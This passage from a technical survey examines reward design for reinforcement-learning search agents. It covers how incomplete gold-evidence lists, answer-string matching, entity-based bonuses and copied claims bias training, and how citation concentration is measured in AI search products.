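| Both listed | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Both listed, two valid unlisted | 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Both listed, two irrelevant | 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| One listed, one valid unlisted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
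| Two valid unlisted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third agents receive the same score, although the second added two extra sources for the reader and the third added two useless pages. An agent that returns both listed documents and u others scores 10/(10 + u), so ten valid additions would halve its score.

The formula includes precision because an agent could otherwise maximise recall by returning everything it found. Chroma starts training with recall weighted 16 times as heavily as precision (β = 4) and reduces this to four times (β = 2), so that the agent first learns to search widely and then to select. With two valid unlisted documents added, the score is 0.94 at the start of training and 0.83 by the end, so the penalty for the same missing labels triples.

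T-Tech's *T-Search* (2026) instead rewards only recall. With this reward, the agent in the second row of the table would score 1, but the last agent would still score 0. T-Tech reports that its own agent ranks 61.3% of the evidence in the top ten when it combines three parallel searches.

### The rewards in full

Chroma's reward has three positive terms: the F-score of the returned documents, trajectory recall, and a bonus of 1.0 for returning a passage that contains the answer. Trajectory recall is the share of listed documents that the agent encountered at any point, including those it later discarded. Without this term, the agent could learn to stop after one or two broad searches.

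Two penalties discourage other unwanted behavior. If the agent uses its tool for discarding passages more than three times in a row, each extra use adds a penalty of 0.1, up to 0.5. Long searches add a penalty that rises from 0 at 64 turns to 0.5 at 128. A minimum reward ensures that every attempt that finishes without an error scores higher than the failed ones.

Harness-1 is another 20-billion-parameter agent, which some of the same researchers developed. A surrounding program keeps track of the documents it has found, and the agent decides which ones to keep. Its reward is

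$$R = 0.7F_2 + 0.3\rho_\tau + 0.8\rho_A + 0.4\rho_{\tau A} + \mathbf{1}[\rho_A > 0] + 0.15\min(\nu/6,\,1) - 0.35\max(\rho_{\tau A} - \rho_A,\,0) - \pi$$

The terms are as follows:

- F₂ is the F-score of the returned documents, and ρ_τ is trajectory recall.
- ρ_A is the share of the listed answer documents that the agent returned, and ρ_τA is the share it encountered.
- The next term is a bonus of 1 for returning at least one listed answer document.
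- ν is the number of different tools the agent used. In a run without this term, the agent mostly repeated broad searches, and its recall levelled off at about 0.53 instead of 0.60.
- The 0.35 term is a penalty for finding answer documents but not returning them.
- π is a penalty for long searches, which begins at 20 turns and never exceeds 0.02.

An agent that returns nothing gets −0.2, and any other correctly formatted attempt gets at least 0.001.

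Suppose a question has one listed answer document and one other listed document. Each agent uses six tools, finishes in fewer than 20 turns and returns everything relevant it encounters. An agent that returns only the two listed documents earns the maximum of 3.35. Adding two valid unlisted documents lowers this to 3.23. An agent that establishes the same facts from two unlisted documents earns 0.15, all of it for using a variety of tools.

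As with the coverage bonus, dividing by the standard deviation can magnify the small difference between 3.35 and 3.23. If two rollouts in a group of four earn 3.35 and the other two earn 3.23, the first pair gets an advantage of +0.87 and the second pair gets −0.87. The agent then becomes less likely to return additional evidence, even though that evidence was valid.

### Labels before and after reinforcement learning

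Both teams also used evidence lists to choose examples for the agent to imitate before reinforcement learning. For *Harness-1*, the researchers had GPT-5.4 run searches and kept only sessions that returned at least 10% of the listed evidence. Chroma kept sessions with high recall, and kept fewer as recall fell. A session that reached the answer through unlisted sources would therefore rarely serve as an example.

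Some of Harness-1's imitation tasks came from BrowseComp-Plus, so valid pages among that benchmark's distractors may have affected which sessions were kept. Harness-1's reinforcement learning used only Chroma's financial tasks, where the search for additional passages should have made the evidence lists more complete.

Longer lists can cause a different problem if the score requires every copy. BrowseComp-Plus sometimes lists two nearly identical documents. Harness-1's program hides near-duplicates from the agent, which then loses credit for the hidden copy. Turning off this filter raised recall from 0.584 to 0.611 on 100 test questions, although the agent gained little new information.

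A model's score can change considerably depending on whether the metric gives full credit for finding any one answer document or measures the share of all of them found. Chroma reports a score of 0.87 for Context-1 on BrowseComp-Plus, apparently the share of questions for which it returned at least one answer document. *Harness-1* reports 0.618 for the same model, but this is the average share of all listed answer documents that it returned. Differences in the test setup may explain part of the gap.

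The developers' own tests show large improvements. Chroma reports that training raised the share of tasks where the agent found an answer document from 54.1% to 79.8%. In *Harness-1*, the agent's average recall over eight benchmarks was 0.730, higher than that of every other open agent tested. Those figures depend on the same kind of labels as the rewards. Harness-1 also did better than the other open agents in a more independent test, which graded the answers other models gave when they were given the returned documents.

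Both teams acknowledge gaps in the labels they tested on. Chroma found that some supposed distractors in SealQA, a set of difficult search questions, contain correct information, and that the dataset's lists of supporting web pages leave some out. Chroma warns that recall can therefore be low even when an agent has found what it needed.

### SID-1 and the cost of large-scale search

SID, which develops search models, used a similar approach to train SID-1. Rumpf and Dauncey (2026) describe the training in *Training SID-1 to beat GPT-5 at search with 1k+ QPS RL*, a guest post for the company that supplied their search system. Each question has a "golden list" of documents, and the reward depends on whether the agent finds them, ranks them correctly and works quickly.

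One of their questions asks for the age gap between the creator of a British soap opera and the prime minister who represented his hometown. The list has four documents, on the soap opera *Brookside*, its creator Phil Redmond, the constituency of Huyton and Harold Wilson. A biography of Wilson that gives both his constituency and his date of birth could replace the last two. An agent that found the first two documents and this biography would have every fact it needed but only half of the listed documents.

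The post describes a remedy for unreachable gold. SID updates a separate copy of a collection and keeps the original for old questions, because the update might remove a document that an old question needs. The post does not discuss missing labels.

Rumpf and Dauncey write that SID's collections range from 5,000 abstracts to "the entire internet". A short list of gold documents is much more likely to omit valid sources at the upper end of that range. According to *Your RAG stack has about a year left*, Machine Learning at Scale's summary of SID's technical report, language models wrote the questions by following links between similar documents. That method could make omissions more common, because similar documents often repeat the same facts.

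According to the same summary, SID reports recall of 0.84 for SID-1 and 0.78 for GPT-5.1 on its own benchmark, which covers the same five subject areas as the training data. SID-1 may search better, but it also trained on lists of gold documents of this kind, so it could have learned which of several valid documents they tend to include. GPT-5.1 had no such training.

Training at this scale would be expensive on the live web. Rumpf and Dauncey use 256 questions per step and 16 attempts per question, and training runs for well over 1,000 steps. Late in training, each attempt makes about 20 searches, which adds up to about 82,000 searches per step. At the commercial price implied by Zhang and colleagues' estimate, 1,000 such steps would cost about $57,000 in search fees alone.

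### Keeping the collection but opening the list

A fixed collection also makes controlled experiments possible. When Chen and colleagues replaced the keyword retriever BM25 with a stronger one, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 70.1% and its average number of searches fell from 23.2 to 21.7. The retriever must account for the difference, because nothing else changed. The accuracy figures do not depend on the evidence lists, so a missing label would not affect them.

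A closed list is harder to justify in training, especially for agents that return documents instead of answers. Context-1 and Harness-1 get nearly all their reward from listed documents, so they get little or no reward for finding a valid source that the builders missed.

Developers can add to the list of gold documents while keeping the collection fixed. Chroma did this for financial filings by searching for more copies before training. Developers could also have an LLM judge check the relevance of unlisted documents as agents return them. Because the documents don't change, developers can save each decision and reuse it in later rollouts. The judge's mistakes would be saved too, so people would need to check the decisions that affect the most rollouts.

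## Rewards that credit the fact instead of the document

A developer can avoid listing every valid document by rewarding the agent for finding the needed fact in any document. The scoring program needs some sign that the agent has the fact, such as the answer appearing in the retrieved text. Such signs work on any website, but they can also appear when the agent has found no evidence for the fact.

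*InfoAgent* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a training rollout that shows both sides. Its agent, also called InfoAgent, is a web-search agent with 14 billion parameters. The question asks which team a baseball pitcher made his major-league debut with, given that he was born in the 1930s in a Virginia county renamed in 1920. The county is Arlington, the pitcher is Bill Dailey, and the answer is the Cleveland Indians.

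The agent's first search returned two Wikipedia pages about the county and a page from a local-history website, which also describes the name change. A later search returned an extract from Dailey's Wikipedia page. The extract gives his birthplace and mentions that he played for Cleveland and Minnesota, but not which team came first. The agent had to open the page to find that out.

### The answer in the retrieved text

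The simplest rule is the retrieval bonus that Jin and colleagues tested in their empirical study, based on whether the reference answer appears anywhere in the retrieved text. An answer in the correct format earns 1 if it is right. If it is wrong, it earns 0.2 or 0.4, depending on model size, plus 0.1 if the retrieved text contains the reference answer. The table shows average exact match over seven question sets.

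| Model and training algorithm | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, PPO | 0.389 | 0.340 |
| 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 0.382 | 0.385 |
| 7 billion parameters, PPO | 0.434 | 0.419 |
| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 0.420 | 0.410 |

Larger bonuses made the results worse. Jin and colleagues suggest that the outcome reward already teaches the agent to write good queries, because finding the right document usually leads to the right answer. They also suggest that the bonus may constrain the search too much, keeping the agent from learning the approach that the outcome reward would have taught it.

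One possible explanation is that the bonus rewards pages with the final answer but not pages that establish the earlier facts. If so, questions that need several facts should suffer more than questions that need only one. They did in two of the four comparisons, but in the other two the changes were about the same for both kinds of question, so the evidence for this explanation is weak. Huang and colleagues did gain from answer matching, especially when they credited the individual search, so how the credit is assigned may matter too.

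This rule removes the false negatives for the last fact in a chain if the source uses the same wording as the reference answer. But in the baseball example, the local-history page would earn no credit because it doesn't mention Cleveland, while the extract about Dailey would earn credit even though it doesn't say where he made his debut. False positives are probably most common when the answer is short, such as "yes" or "13", because those strings appear on many unrelated pages.

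### Entities along the solution path

A developer can give credit for intermediate facts if they know which people, places and works the agent has to identify. Many developers already have this information because they build hard questions by taking a chain of named entities and replacing the names with vague descriptions. They usually discard the names afterwards.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision*, keep the names for the reward. Their method, E-GRPO, counts how many of them appear, letter for letter, in the agent's own reasoning. If γ is the share of names that a rollout mentions and γ_max is the highest share in its group, the reward is

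$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \alpha \, \gamma / \gamma_{\max} & \text{if the answer is wrong} \\ 0 & \text{if the rollout is malformed or too long} \end{cases}$$

If no rollout in the group mentions any of the names, the bonus is zero.

Before training, Zhao and colleagues checked whether the names are a useful signal. They ran a 7-billion-parameter agent eight times on each question and compared its successful and failed rollouts. On average, the successful rollouts mentioned more of the names for 1,939 questions, while the failed rollouts mentioned more for 487.

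The reward also improved the agents' answers. A 7-billion-parameter agent trained on a local copy of Wikipedia averaged 64.2% accuracy over seven question sets, compared with 61.4% under the outcome reward alone. For an agent of the same size trained on the live web, accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 6.3% to 9.3%. A 30-billion-parameter agent gained less, between 0.6 and 1.4 points on four benchmarks. Performance was best with α at 0.3 and was lower on most benchmarks at 0.5.

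E-GRPO doesn't check documents, so an agent can earn credit for a fact from any source. The agent can still miss credit if it writes "Arlington" where the stored name is "Arlington County", or if it reaches the answer without going through one of the entities. The questions come from Wikipedia entities, so the stored names may also follow Wikipedia's usage.

The larger risk is that an agent earns credit for a name without finding a source for it. The agent could recall the name from memory, guess that the county might be Arlington, Fairfax or Loudoun, or mention an entity while ruling it out. A reward based on retrieved documents avoids this problem. E-GRPO's agents made fewer searches than those trained on the outcome reward, which could mean that they searched more directly or that they relied more on memory. Their better answers show that they learned more than how to list names, but don't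 show that they found a source for each name.

#### Counting how many results mention the entity

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *QREF*, look for entities in the search results instead. They train an 8-billion-parameter model to rewrite the queries of an existing search agent. For each step, the training data lists the entities that the agent should find. The program runs the original and rewritten queries on the web and scores each entity as follows:

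| Original queries | Rewritten queries | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Missed it | Found it | +1.0 |
| Found it | Found it | +0.1 |
| Found it | Missed it | −0.8 |
| Missed it | Missed it | −0.2 |

The reward is the average score over the entities, with a penalty for queries that cannot be used or that return nothing.

A query counts as finding an entity only if about 30% of its results mention it, which means at least three results out of ten. The threshold presumably stops a stray mention from earning credit, but it also makes the reward depend on repetition. Suppose the original query returns three copies of a press release that names the entity, and the rewritten query returns the official record the press release was based on. If that record is the only result of the rewritten query that names the entity, the program treats the entity as lost and gives the rewrite −0.8, even though the rewrite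 found the original source.

The reward nevertheless worked well on average. Chen and colleagues first taught the rewriting model to imitate GPT-5.2, then trained it further with this reward. The second stage improved accuracy in seven of eight combinations of agent and benchmark. WebSailor's accuracy on BrowseComp, for example, rose from 15.56% to 17.61%, compared with 10.82% without any rewriting or filtering of results.

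#### InfoAgent's three ways to match an entity

Zhang and colleagues also stored the entities behind each question, along with the web page each one came from. They compared three ways of deciding whether a rollout had found an entity:

- The entity's name appears in the rollout.
- The address of its stored source page appears in the rollout.
- A small language model scores the retrieved text as relevant to the entity's name.

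The table applies these tests to the baseball example, assuming that the stored entities are Arlington County and Bill Dailey and that their source pages are their Wikipedia articles. The last row is invented.

| Retrieved text | What it establishes | Name | Address | Likely decision of the language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local-history page | The county's change of name | Match | No match | Match |
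| Extract from Dailey's Wikipedia page | His birthplace | Match | Match | Match |
| Arlington County's parking rules | Nothing useful | Match | No match | Match |

Matching the address ties the label to the corpus again, so the local-history page fails even though it establishes the fact. The other two tests accept that page, but they also accept the parking rules. The language model checks whether a text is relevant to "Arlington County", not whether it shows that the county changed its name in 1920.

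Zhang and colleagues chose the language model because it gave the most non-zero scores on sampled rollouts, but this does not show that it was the most accurate of the three. It may have credited valid pages that the exact matches missed, but it may also have credited more irrelevant ones. Comparing its decisions with human labels would distinguish these possibilities, as it does for other LLM relevance judges.

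The bonus did not help InfoAgent. The weight λ sets how much an incorrect rollout can earn for the entities it found:

| Benchmark | No bonus (λ = 0) | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 15.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 29.2% | 26.8% | 28.0% |
| Xbench-DeepSearch | 40.9% | 39.6% | 37.5% |

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. The bonus goes to the whole rollout, so the model gets no clear signal about which search found the entity. The training questions may also have been easy enough for the outcome reward to be sufficient.

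The choice of questions supports the second explanation. Zhang and colleagues kept those that the agent had answered correctly in one to three of four attempts. If the agent has a 50% chance of success on a question, all eight rollouts in a group will fail only 0.4% of the time, and even at 25% the figure is only 10%. Partial credit should help most when every rollout fails, so the bonus probably had few opportunities to make a difference. Its weight may also have been too high. Zhang and colleagues report no results for weights between 0 and 0.5, while E-GRPO did best at 0.3, although the two methods scale the bonus differently.

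### Improvement in a fixed model's answer

Another approach is to test whether the retrieved documents help a language model answer the question. *s3* (2025) trains an agent that only searches, and a separate model, which stays the same throughout training, writes the answer. The reward compares that model's accuracy on two sets of documents:

$$R = \text{Acc}(\text{agent's documents}) - \text{Acc}(\text{documents from one ordinary search})$$

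If the fixed model answers correctly only with the agent's documents, the reward is 1. If it answers correctly with both sets or with neither, the reward is 0. If the agent's documents turn a correct answer into a wrong one, the reward is −1.

The paper reports that its agent, trained on 2,400 questions, outperformed agents trained on more than 70 times as much data. That comparison covers the whole design, including the separate answering model, so the reward alone may not explain the advantage.

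This reward treats a newspaper, a university page and a Wikipedia article equally if each leads to the right answer. It also gives less credit for memory than an ordinary outcome reward. If the fixed model already knows the answer, it will probably answer correctly with either set of documents, and the agent then gets no reward. The disadvantage is that the agent also gets no reward for finding good evidence on those questions, or for finding two of the three facts needed if the fixed model still answers wrongly.

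The method gives a false positive when a page states the right answer without supporting it. If a forum post just says "Cleveland", the fixed answering model may repeat it, and the agent then gets full credit. The method also requires running that model after each rollout, and Chroma rejected an outcome reward for Context-1 because of this extra step.

### Checking each claim against the retrieved evidence

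For longer answers, a developer can score each factual claim separately. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) does this for an agent that answers customers' questions about a company's referral programme. The reference answers were past replies by human operators, who could see customer records that the agent could not.

These references have the same fault as unreachable gold. A language model split 2,760 replies into 8,680 factual claims, checked them against the agent's knowledge base and the tool records, and found full support for 74.8%. In 45.2% of the replies, at least one claim or question remained unresolved. Gaps in the customer records caused about half of the unresolved claims, so an agent that learned to copy those claims would state things it could not verify.

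Stoianov and colleagues used the unresolved claims to find gaps in the knowledge base and tools. They used the verified ones as targets for coverage. The reward combines coverage, c, with precision, p, which measures how well the sources the agent retrieved support the claims in its answer. They tried several versions:

| Reward | Answers with unsupported claims or other grounding errors | Responses that met the customer's need |
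|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% |
| Coverage of verified claims only | 76.7% | 86.8% |
| F1 of precision and coverage of all operator claims | 39.1% | 72.6% |
| F1 of precision and coverage of verified claims | 32.5% | 68.3% |

Removing the unverifiable claims from the targets lowered the error rate by 6.6 points, but the agent met the customer's need less often. Rewarding coverage alone produced the highest error rate, even though all its targets were verified, because the reward did not penalize unsupported claims.

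The final reward replaces F1 with p(0.3 + 0.7c), where c also reflects whether the answer meets the customer's need. It adds a small bonus for retrieval and multiplies the total by penalties for breaking rules or writing too much. The table compares the two main formulas before any bonus or penalty.

| Answer | p | c | F1 | p(0.3 + 0.7c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supported, covers every verified claim | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
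| Fully supported, covers none of them | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Covers them all, but half its claims lack support | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

An answer that uses different but well-supported facts no longer scores zero, though it still scores far below one that matches the operator. Changing the formula lowered the error rate from 17.2% to 12.3%, with the retrieval bonus and a penalty for rule violations held fixed. After further changes to the penalties, the final agent's error rate was 8.6%, compared with 13.6% for the same base model trained to imitate GPT-5.5.

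In a live test against the company's older scripted bot, the share of conversations closed without a human operator rose from 63.3% to 80.8%. The new system also had different tools and a different knowledge base, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the reward.

Precision needs no gold evidence set, and any retrieved source can support a claim. But it only measures whether the answer agrees with the source. In this study, the sources were an editor-maintained knowledge base of 12 files and the company's own records. On the open web, a false claim taken from a false page could receive full precision.

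### Giving the bonus only to failed rollouts

E-GRPO and InfoAgent also limit the bonus to rollouts with a wrong answer, as Jin and colleagues did. This fix does not depend on how the two methods recognise a fact, so a developer could use it with an ordinary list of documents.

InfoAgent's formula for this contains what appears to be a misprint. Equation 8 reads

$$r = \max(r_{\text{correctness}} + \lambda r_{\text{recall}},\, 1)$$

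Taking the maximum sets a lower limit of 1. At λ = 0.9, a wrong answer with half the entities would score max(0.45, 1) = 1, the same as a right answer. But according to the text, only a correct answer can earn the highest score, which requires "min" to set an upper limit of 1. The training curves also fit an upper limit. At λ = 0.9, the average reward was about 0.2 higher than without the bonus, whereas the printed formula would have kept every reward at 1 or above.

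Because "min" caps the total at 1, a right answer scores 1 however many entities the agent found. This has the same effect as withholding the bonus from right answers. The table shows a group of four rollouts with a bonus of 0.3 for full coverage. All four found every needed fact, but two used only unlisted sources.

| Rollout | Reward, bonus for all | Reward, bonus for failures only | Advantage, bonus for failures only | Same, with complete labels |
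|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, listed sources | 1.3 | 1.0 | +0.84 | +0.87 |
| Right, unlisted sources | 1.0 | 1.0 | +0.84 | +0.87 |
| Wrong, listed sources | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.54 | −0.87 |
| Wrong, unlisted sources | 0 | 0 | −1.14 | −0.87 |

The two right answers now have the same advantage. If every rollout in a group is right, they all score 1 and the model does not change, so the missing labels cannot do harm there. The narrower rule that Huang and colleagues left untested, which would switch off the bonus when all the answers in a group are right, would have the same effect in these groups.

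The bias remains among the wrong answers. The last two rollouts found the same facts, but training discourages the one with unlisted sources about twice as strongly as the other.

The effect is larger in groups where all four rollouts fail, which are also the groups the bonus is meant for. Suppose one rollout found all the facts in listed sources, one found them all in unlisted sources, one found half in listed sources, and one found nothing. Their rewards are 0.3, 0, 0.15 and 0, which gives advantages of +1.31, −0.78, +0.26 and −0.78. The rollout with unlisted sources gets the same negative advantage as the one that found nothing, whereas with complete labels it would have received +0.78. A smaller bonus would leave these advantages unchanged.

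E-GRPO can fail to credit valid evidence when an entity appears under another name or the agent takes a different route to the answer, just as document-based rewards can when a source is unlisted. These cases are probably rarer than unlisted documents, so combining E-GRPO's matching rule with its limit on the bonus should leave less bias than either change alone.

However, with this repair the bonus no longer discourages lucky guesses. The repair also relies on the reference answer, so if that answer is outdated, the program treats a current, correct answer as a failure and the protection no longer applies.

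Stoianov and colleagues also cap their reward at 1, but their cap does not similarly protect answers that use different sources or facts. A cap rewards correct answers equally only if being correct is enough to reach it, and under their reward a fully supported answer that covers none of the operator's claims starts at 0.3.

### Copies of the same claim

If a reward accepts any source, the developer has to decide which pages count as evidence. Many websites repeat claims without checking them, and such a page is weaker evidence for a fact than the page that establishes it.

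*EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) tested how agents handle such copies. It used 1,114 questions that need several facts. Each question had an identified primary passage stating the answer in a 2018 snapshot of Wikipedia. The study added one, three or eight paraphrased copies of a false answer and left the primary passage in place. The agents could search up to four times and saw three passages per search.

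The table covers questions that each agent had answered correctly before the copies were added.

| Agent | Reached the primary passage, one copy | Reached it, eight copies | Gave the false answer with eight copies, passage reached | Same, passage not reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained for search | 52.6% | 20.1% | 30.8% | 69.7% |
| Trained on exact match | 72.0% | 31.2% | 33.7% | 81.9% |
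| Trained with a penalty for wrong answers | 65.4% | 22.1% | 24.5% | 84.5% |

The copies misled agents mainly by keeping the primary passage out of the search results. Agents that found the primary passage gave the false answer far less often, and eight copies misled them about as often as one. Some of this difference may arise because the primary passage is probably easier to find for easier questions. The agents also searched less. One trained by the Search-R1 method tended to stop once a passage stated an answer, and its average number of searches fell from 2.49 to about 1.9 when there were eight copies, whether they repeated a true claim or a false one.

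Eight copies are a severe test for an agent that can see at most 12 passages, but they show why agreement among pages is weak evidence that the pages are independent. Suppose two answers are equally likely and a writer who checks gets it right 70% of the time. If eight writers check independently and agree, the odds that they are right are about 880 to 1, but if seven of them copied the eighth, the odds are only 7 to 3.

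All four kinds of reward can credit copies. An answer-string reward credits a page that repeats the right answer without evidence, and so does a reward based on the improvement in a fixed model's answer. Chen and colleagues' threshold directly favours repetition. These rewards would rarely credit a copy of a false answer during training, because the false answer does not match the reference. But the agent can still learn to stop at the first page that states an answer, and when it later searches without a reference answer, the answer on that page may be false. Claim-level precision can credit a copy of a false answer even during training, because the copy supports the false claim.

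### Requiring the primary passage

Yang and colleagues address this with a reward that distinguishes the source from its copies. The agent gets 1 for a right answer if it retrieved the primary passage and a smaller amount if it did not. Declining to answer earns 0 if the collection contains the answer and 1 if the researchers removed it. A wrong answer earns −λ.

The agent receives a separate bonus for retrieving the primary passage and the articles that lead to it, regardless of its answer. Before reinforcement learning, the agent also learns to imitate searches that continue after finding the copies.

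The penalty discourages guessing, which was also a problem when Wikipedia pages were missing. When Yang and colleagues removed the evidence for questions, Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 47% of them before training on exact match and between 3% and 14% afterward. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −λ and declining 0, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ).

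Dividing by the standard deviation would defeat this rule. In a group of wrong answers and refusals, the division cancels λ, so the advantages are the same at every positive λ. It cancels the weight on a small coverage bonus in the same way when all answers score alike. With λ at 0.1, training with the division led the agent to decline 61% to 79% of questions it could have answered. Yang and colleagues therefore only subtract a baseline.

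With eight copies of the false claim, the finished 7-billion-parameter agent gave the false answer on 29% to 31% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, at least 30 points lower than seven other trained agents. It reached the primary passage in 26% to 27% of rollouts, nearly four times the earlier rate. That puts the earlier rate at about 7%, so these rates probably cover all questions, including those the agent could not answer before.

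This reward still depends on a listed passage. If an agent used an unlisted page that established the fact independently, it would receive only the reduced amount meant for copies. A developer could list several primary passages, but someone would have to find them and check that each rests on its own evidence. An LLM relevance judge that reads one page at a time cannot do that check, because it cannot tell whether two pages that agree got the fact from the same source.

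## Do incomplete labels narrow the range of sources?

A missing label distorts the update for one question. An agent's range of sources will shrink only if the missing labels favour the same sites across many questions and the agent learns to recognise those sites. Labels drawn from a single corpus are the most likely cause, because a list taken entirely from Wikipedia favours Wikipedia on every question.

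### A model with two sites

Suppose sites A and B answer every question equally well, but the gold evidence set lists only pages from A. The agent consults one site per question and at first picks each half the time. A correct answer earns the same reward from either site, so the rewards differ only in the evidence bonus. Using A earns a bonus of 0.25, the weight Huang and colleagues gave to coverage, and using B earns no bonus.

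Many training programs also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as PaSa's does. The penalty stops the model from changing its behaviour drastically for a small gain in reward. It is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities are from those of the starting model. If p is the probability of choosing A,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p) = p \ln\frac{p}{0.5} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{0.5}$$

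This is 0 when p is still 0.5 and about 0.69 when the agent always chooses the same site. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training maximises

$$J(p) = 0.25\,p - 0.1\,\mathrm{KL}(p)$$

The derivative of J is 0.25 − 0.1 ln(p/(1 − p)). Setting it to zero gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{0.25/0.1} = e^{2.5} \approx 12.2$$

so p is about 0.924. The table shows why the agent stops there.

| Use of site A | Average bonus | Penalty | Total |
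|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 75% | 0.188 | 0.013 | 0.174 |
| 92.4% | 0.231 | 0.042 | 0.189 |
| 100% | 0.250 | 0.069 | 0.181 |

The agent ends up using A about 92% of the time, although B is just as good. If the list included both sites, either choice would earn the bonus and the agent would stay at 50%.

The result depends on the ratio of the bonus to the penalty weight. With a bonus of 0.05, or with the original bonus and a penalty weight of 0.5, the agent would move only to 62%. The result also depends on how consistently the same site is listed. If A were the listed site for 80% of questions and B for the other 20%, and the agent could not predict which, the average advantage of choosing A would be 0.15 and the agent would settle at 82%. With an even split it would stay at 50%, even though half of the valid sources would still lack a label. Random gaps therefore reduce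 the agent's reward without narrowing its range of sources.

Several of the model's assumptions make the shift larger than it would be in practice. A real agent chooses a query, and the search engine determines which sites appear. An agent that retrieves both sites in one search earns the full coverage bonus and has no reason to avoid B. Training may also end long before the agent reaches the optimum.

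The model's assumption that the bonus is unscaled works in the other direction. GRPO usually divides by the group's standard deviation. When all the rollouts answer correctly, as in the example with four rollouts, this division cancels the weight of the bonus. With groups of eight and the same penalty weight, the two forces would then balance only after the agent had almost stopped using B, whatever the size of the bonus.

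### The effective number of domains

To test whether this happens, researchers need a measure of how many sites an agent really uses. Counting every domain it ever cites would give a site cited once the same importance as one cited a thousand times. The effective number of domains takes the shares into account. If s₁ to s_m are the shares of citations that go to each domain,

$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i \ln s_i\right)$$

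The negated sum is the entropy of the shares, which is highest when they are equal. Four domains with 25% each give an effective number of 4. If the shares are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the entropy is 0.94 and the effective number is about 2.6. In the two-site model, the effective number falls from 2 to 1.3.

Many studies instead report the Gini index, which is 0 when all domains have equal shares and approaches 1 as a few domains take nearly everything. It can be misleading because adding rarely cited domains raises it. Suppose an agent cites two domains 50 times each, then cites ten new domains once each. The Gini index rises from 0 to 0.74, which looks like a much narrower range, while the effective number rises from 2 to 3.1.

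Neither measure shows whether the domains are independent. Ten sites that reprint one press release count as ten.

### Citations in AI search products

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news questions to four AI tools and analysed more than 2,500 links. Google produced an AI Overview, the summary above its search results, for only 61 of the questions. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) gives the share of answers that cited each outlet, and Tobitt's *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (2026) gives the share of links to news outlets.

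| Tool | Most-cited outlet | Share of news links | Share of answers citing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews | BBC | 41% | 52.5% |
| Google Gemini | The Guardian | 37% | 53% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 31% | 36% |
| ChatGPT | The Guardian | 27% | 58% |

The two columns rank the tools differently. ChatGPT's most-cited outlet appeared in a larger share of answers than any other tool's, but it made up the smallest share of links, so the measured concentration depends heavily on whether researchers count answers or links. A language model wrote the questions. All four tools ran in October and November 2025, and according to the report, the sources can change overnight. IPPR compared the results with the most popular outlets in the UK, but the published figures don't include an ordinary search engine's results for the same questions, which would show how much of the concentration the AI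 tools added.

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) used a larger sample of questions from real users. The sample contains 366,087 citations from 12 models by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, collected between March and May 2025. About 9% of the citations point to news outlets.

| Provider | News domains cited | Share of the top 20 | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 707 | 67.3% | 0.83 |
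| Google | 881 | 31.9% | 0.69 |
| Perplexity | 1,430 | 28.5% | 0.77 |

Perplexity cites many outlets just once or twice, so it has a higher Gini index than Google even though its top 20 outlets have a smaller share of citations. Yang doesn't calculate an effective number of outlets, but the shares of the top 20 set limits on it. The number is at most about 70 for OpenAI, even if the remaining citations are spread as evenly as possible, and at least about 90 for Google and 100 for Perplexity. OpenAI's models therefore drew on the narrowest range of news outlets. Reuters alone received 22.8% of their news citations.

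Earlier audits found that ordinary search engines also favor a few popular outlets, so the same pattern in an AI search product is weak evidence that its training is the cause.

### Wider claims and wider topics

Two large studies found that AI search or retrieval widened what people would read, but neither counted websites.

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared 27 language models with a Google search on 155 topics. They sent each model 200 differently worded requests per topic, split the responses into 70 million claims and grouped claims with the same meaning. They then adjusted the samples so that models with many rare claims would not be underrated, and calculated the effective number of claims with the formula above.

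The first 40 Google results had an effective number of 3,110 claims per topic on average, while the most varied model, GPT-5, had 2,621. Giving the models text from the first 20 search results raised their effective number by about 656 on average, from an estimated 940. The increase was larger for countries whose topics had more varied search results (a correlation of 0.73).

Retrieval made the models' claims more varied, but still less varied than what a reader would find in the search results directly. The researchers built a simple retrieval system in which a program selected passages by similarity, so they did not test models that choose their own searches or the way any product selects sources. The range of claims can also differ from the range of sources, because a system could make many different claims from one website or repeat one claim from many.

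*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses a randomised experiment with 37,561 readers who used *The Washington Post*'s own search in October and early November 2024. Of these, 26,639 saw the usual list of articles. The other 10,922 saw an AI answer with links to up to five articles, above the same kind of list.

Readers who got AI answers consumed a wider range of topics. Out of 58 topics, the effective number per reader rose from 4.58 to 5.55, and the effective number for each group as a whole rose from 44.4 to 46.4. The ten most popular topics' share of consumption fell by about four percentage points. Readers also had more topics in common, so the wider range did not come from splitting the audience.

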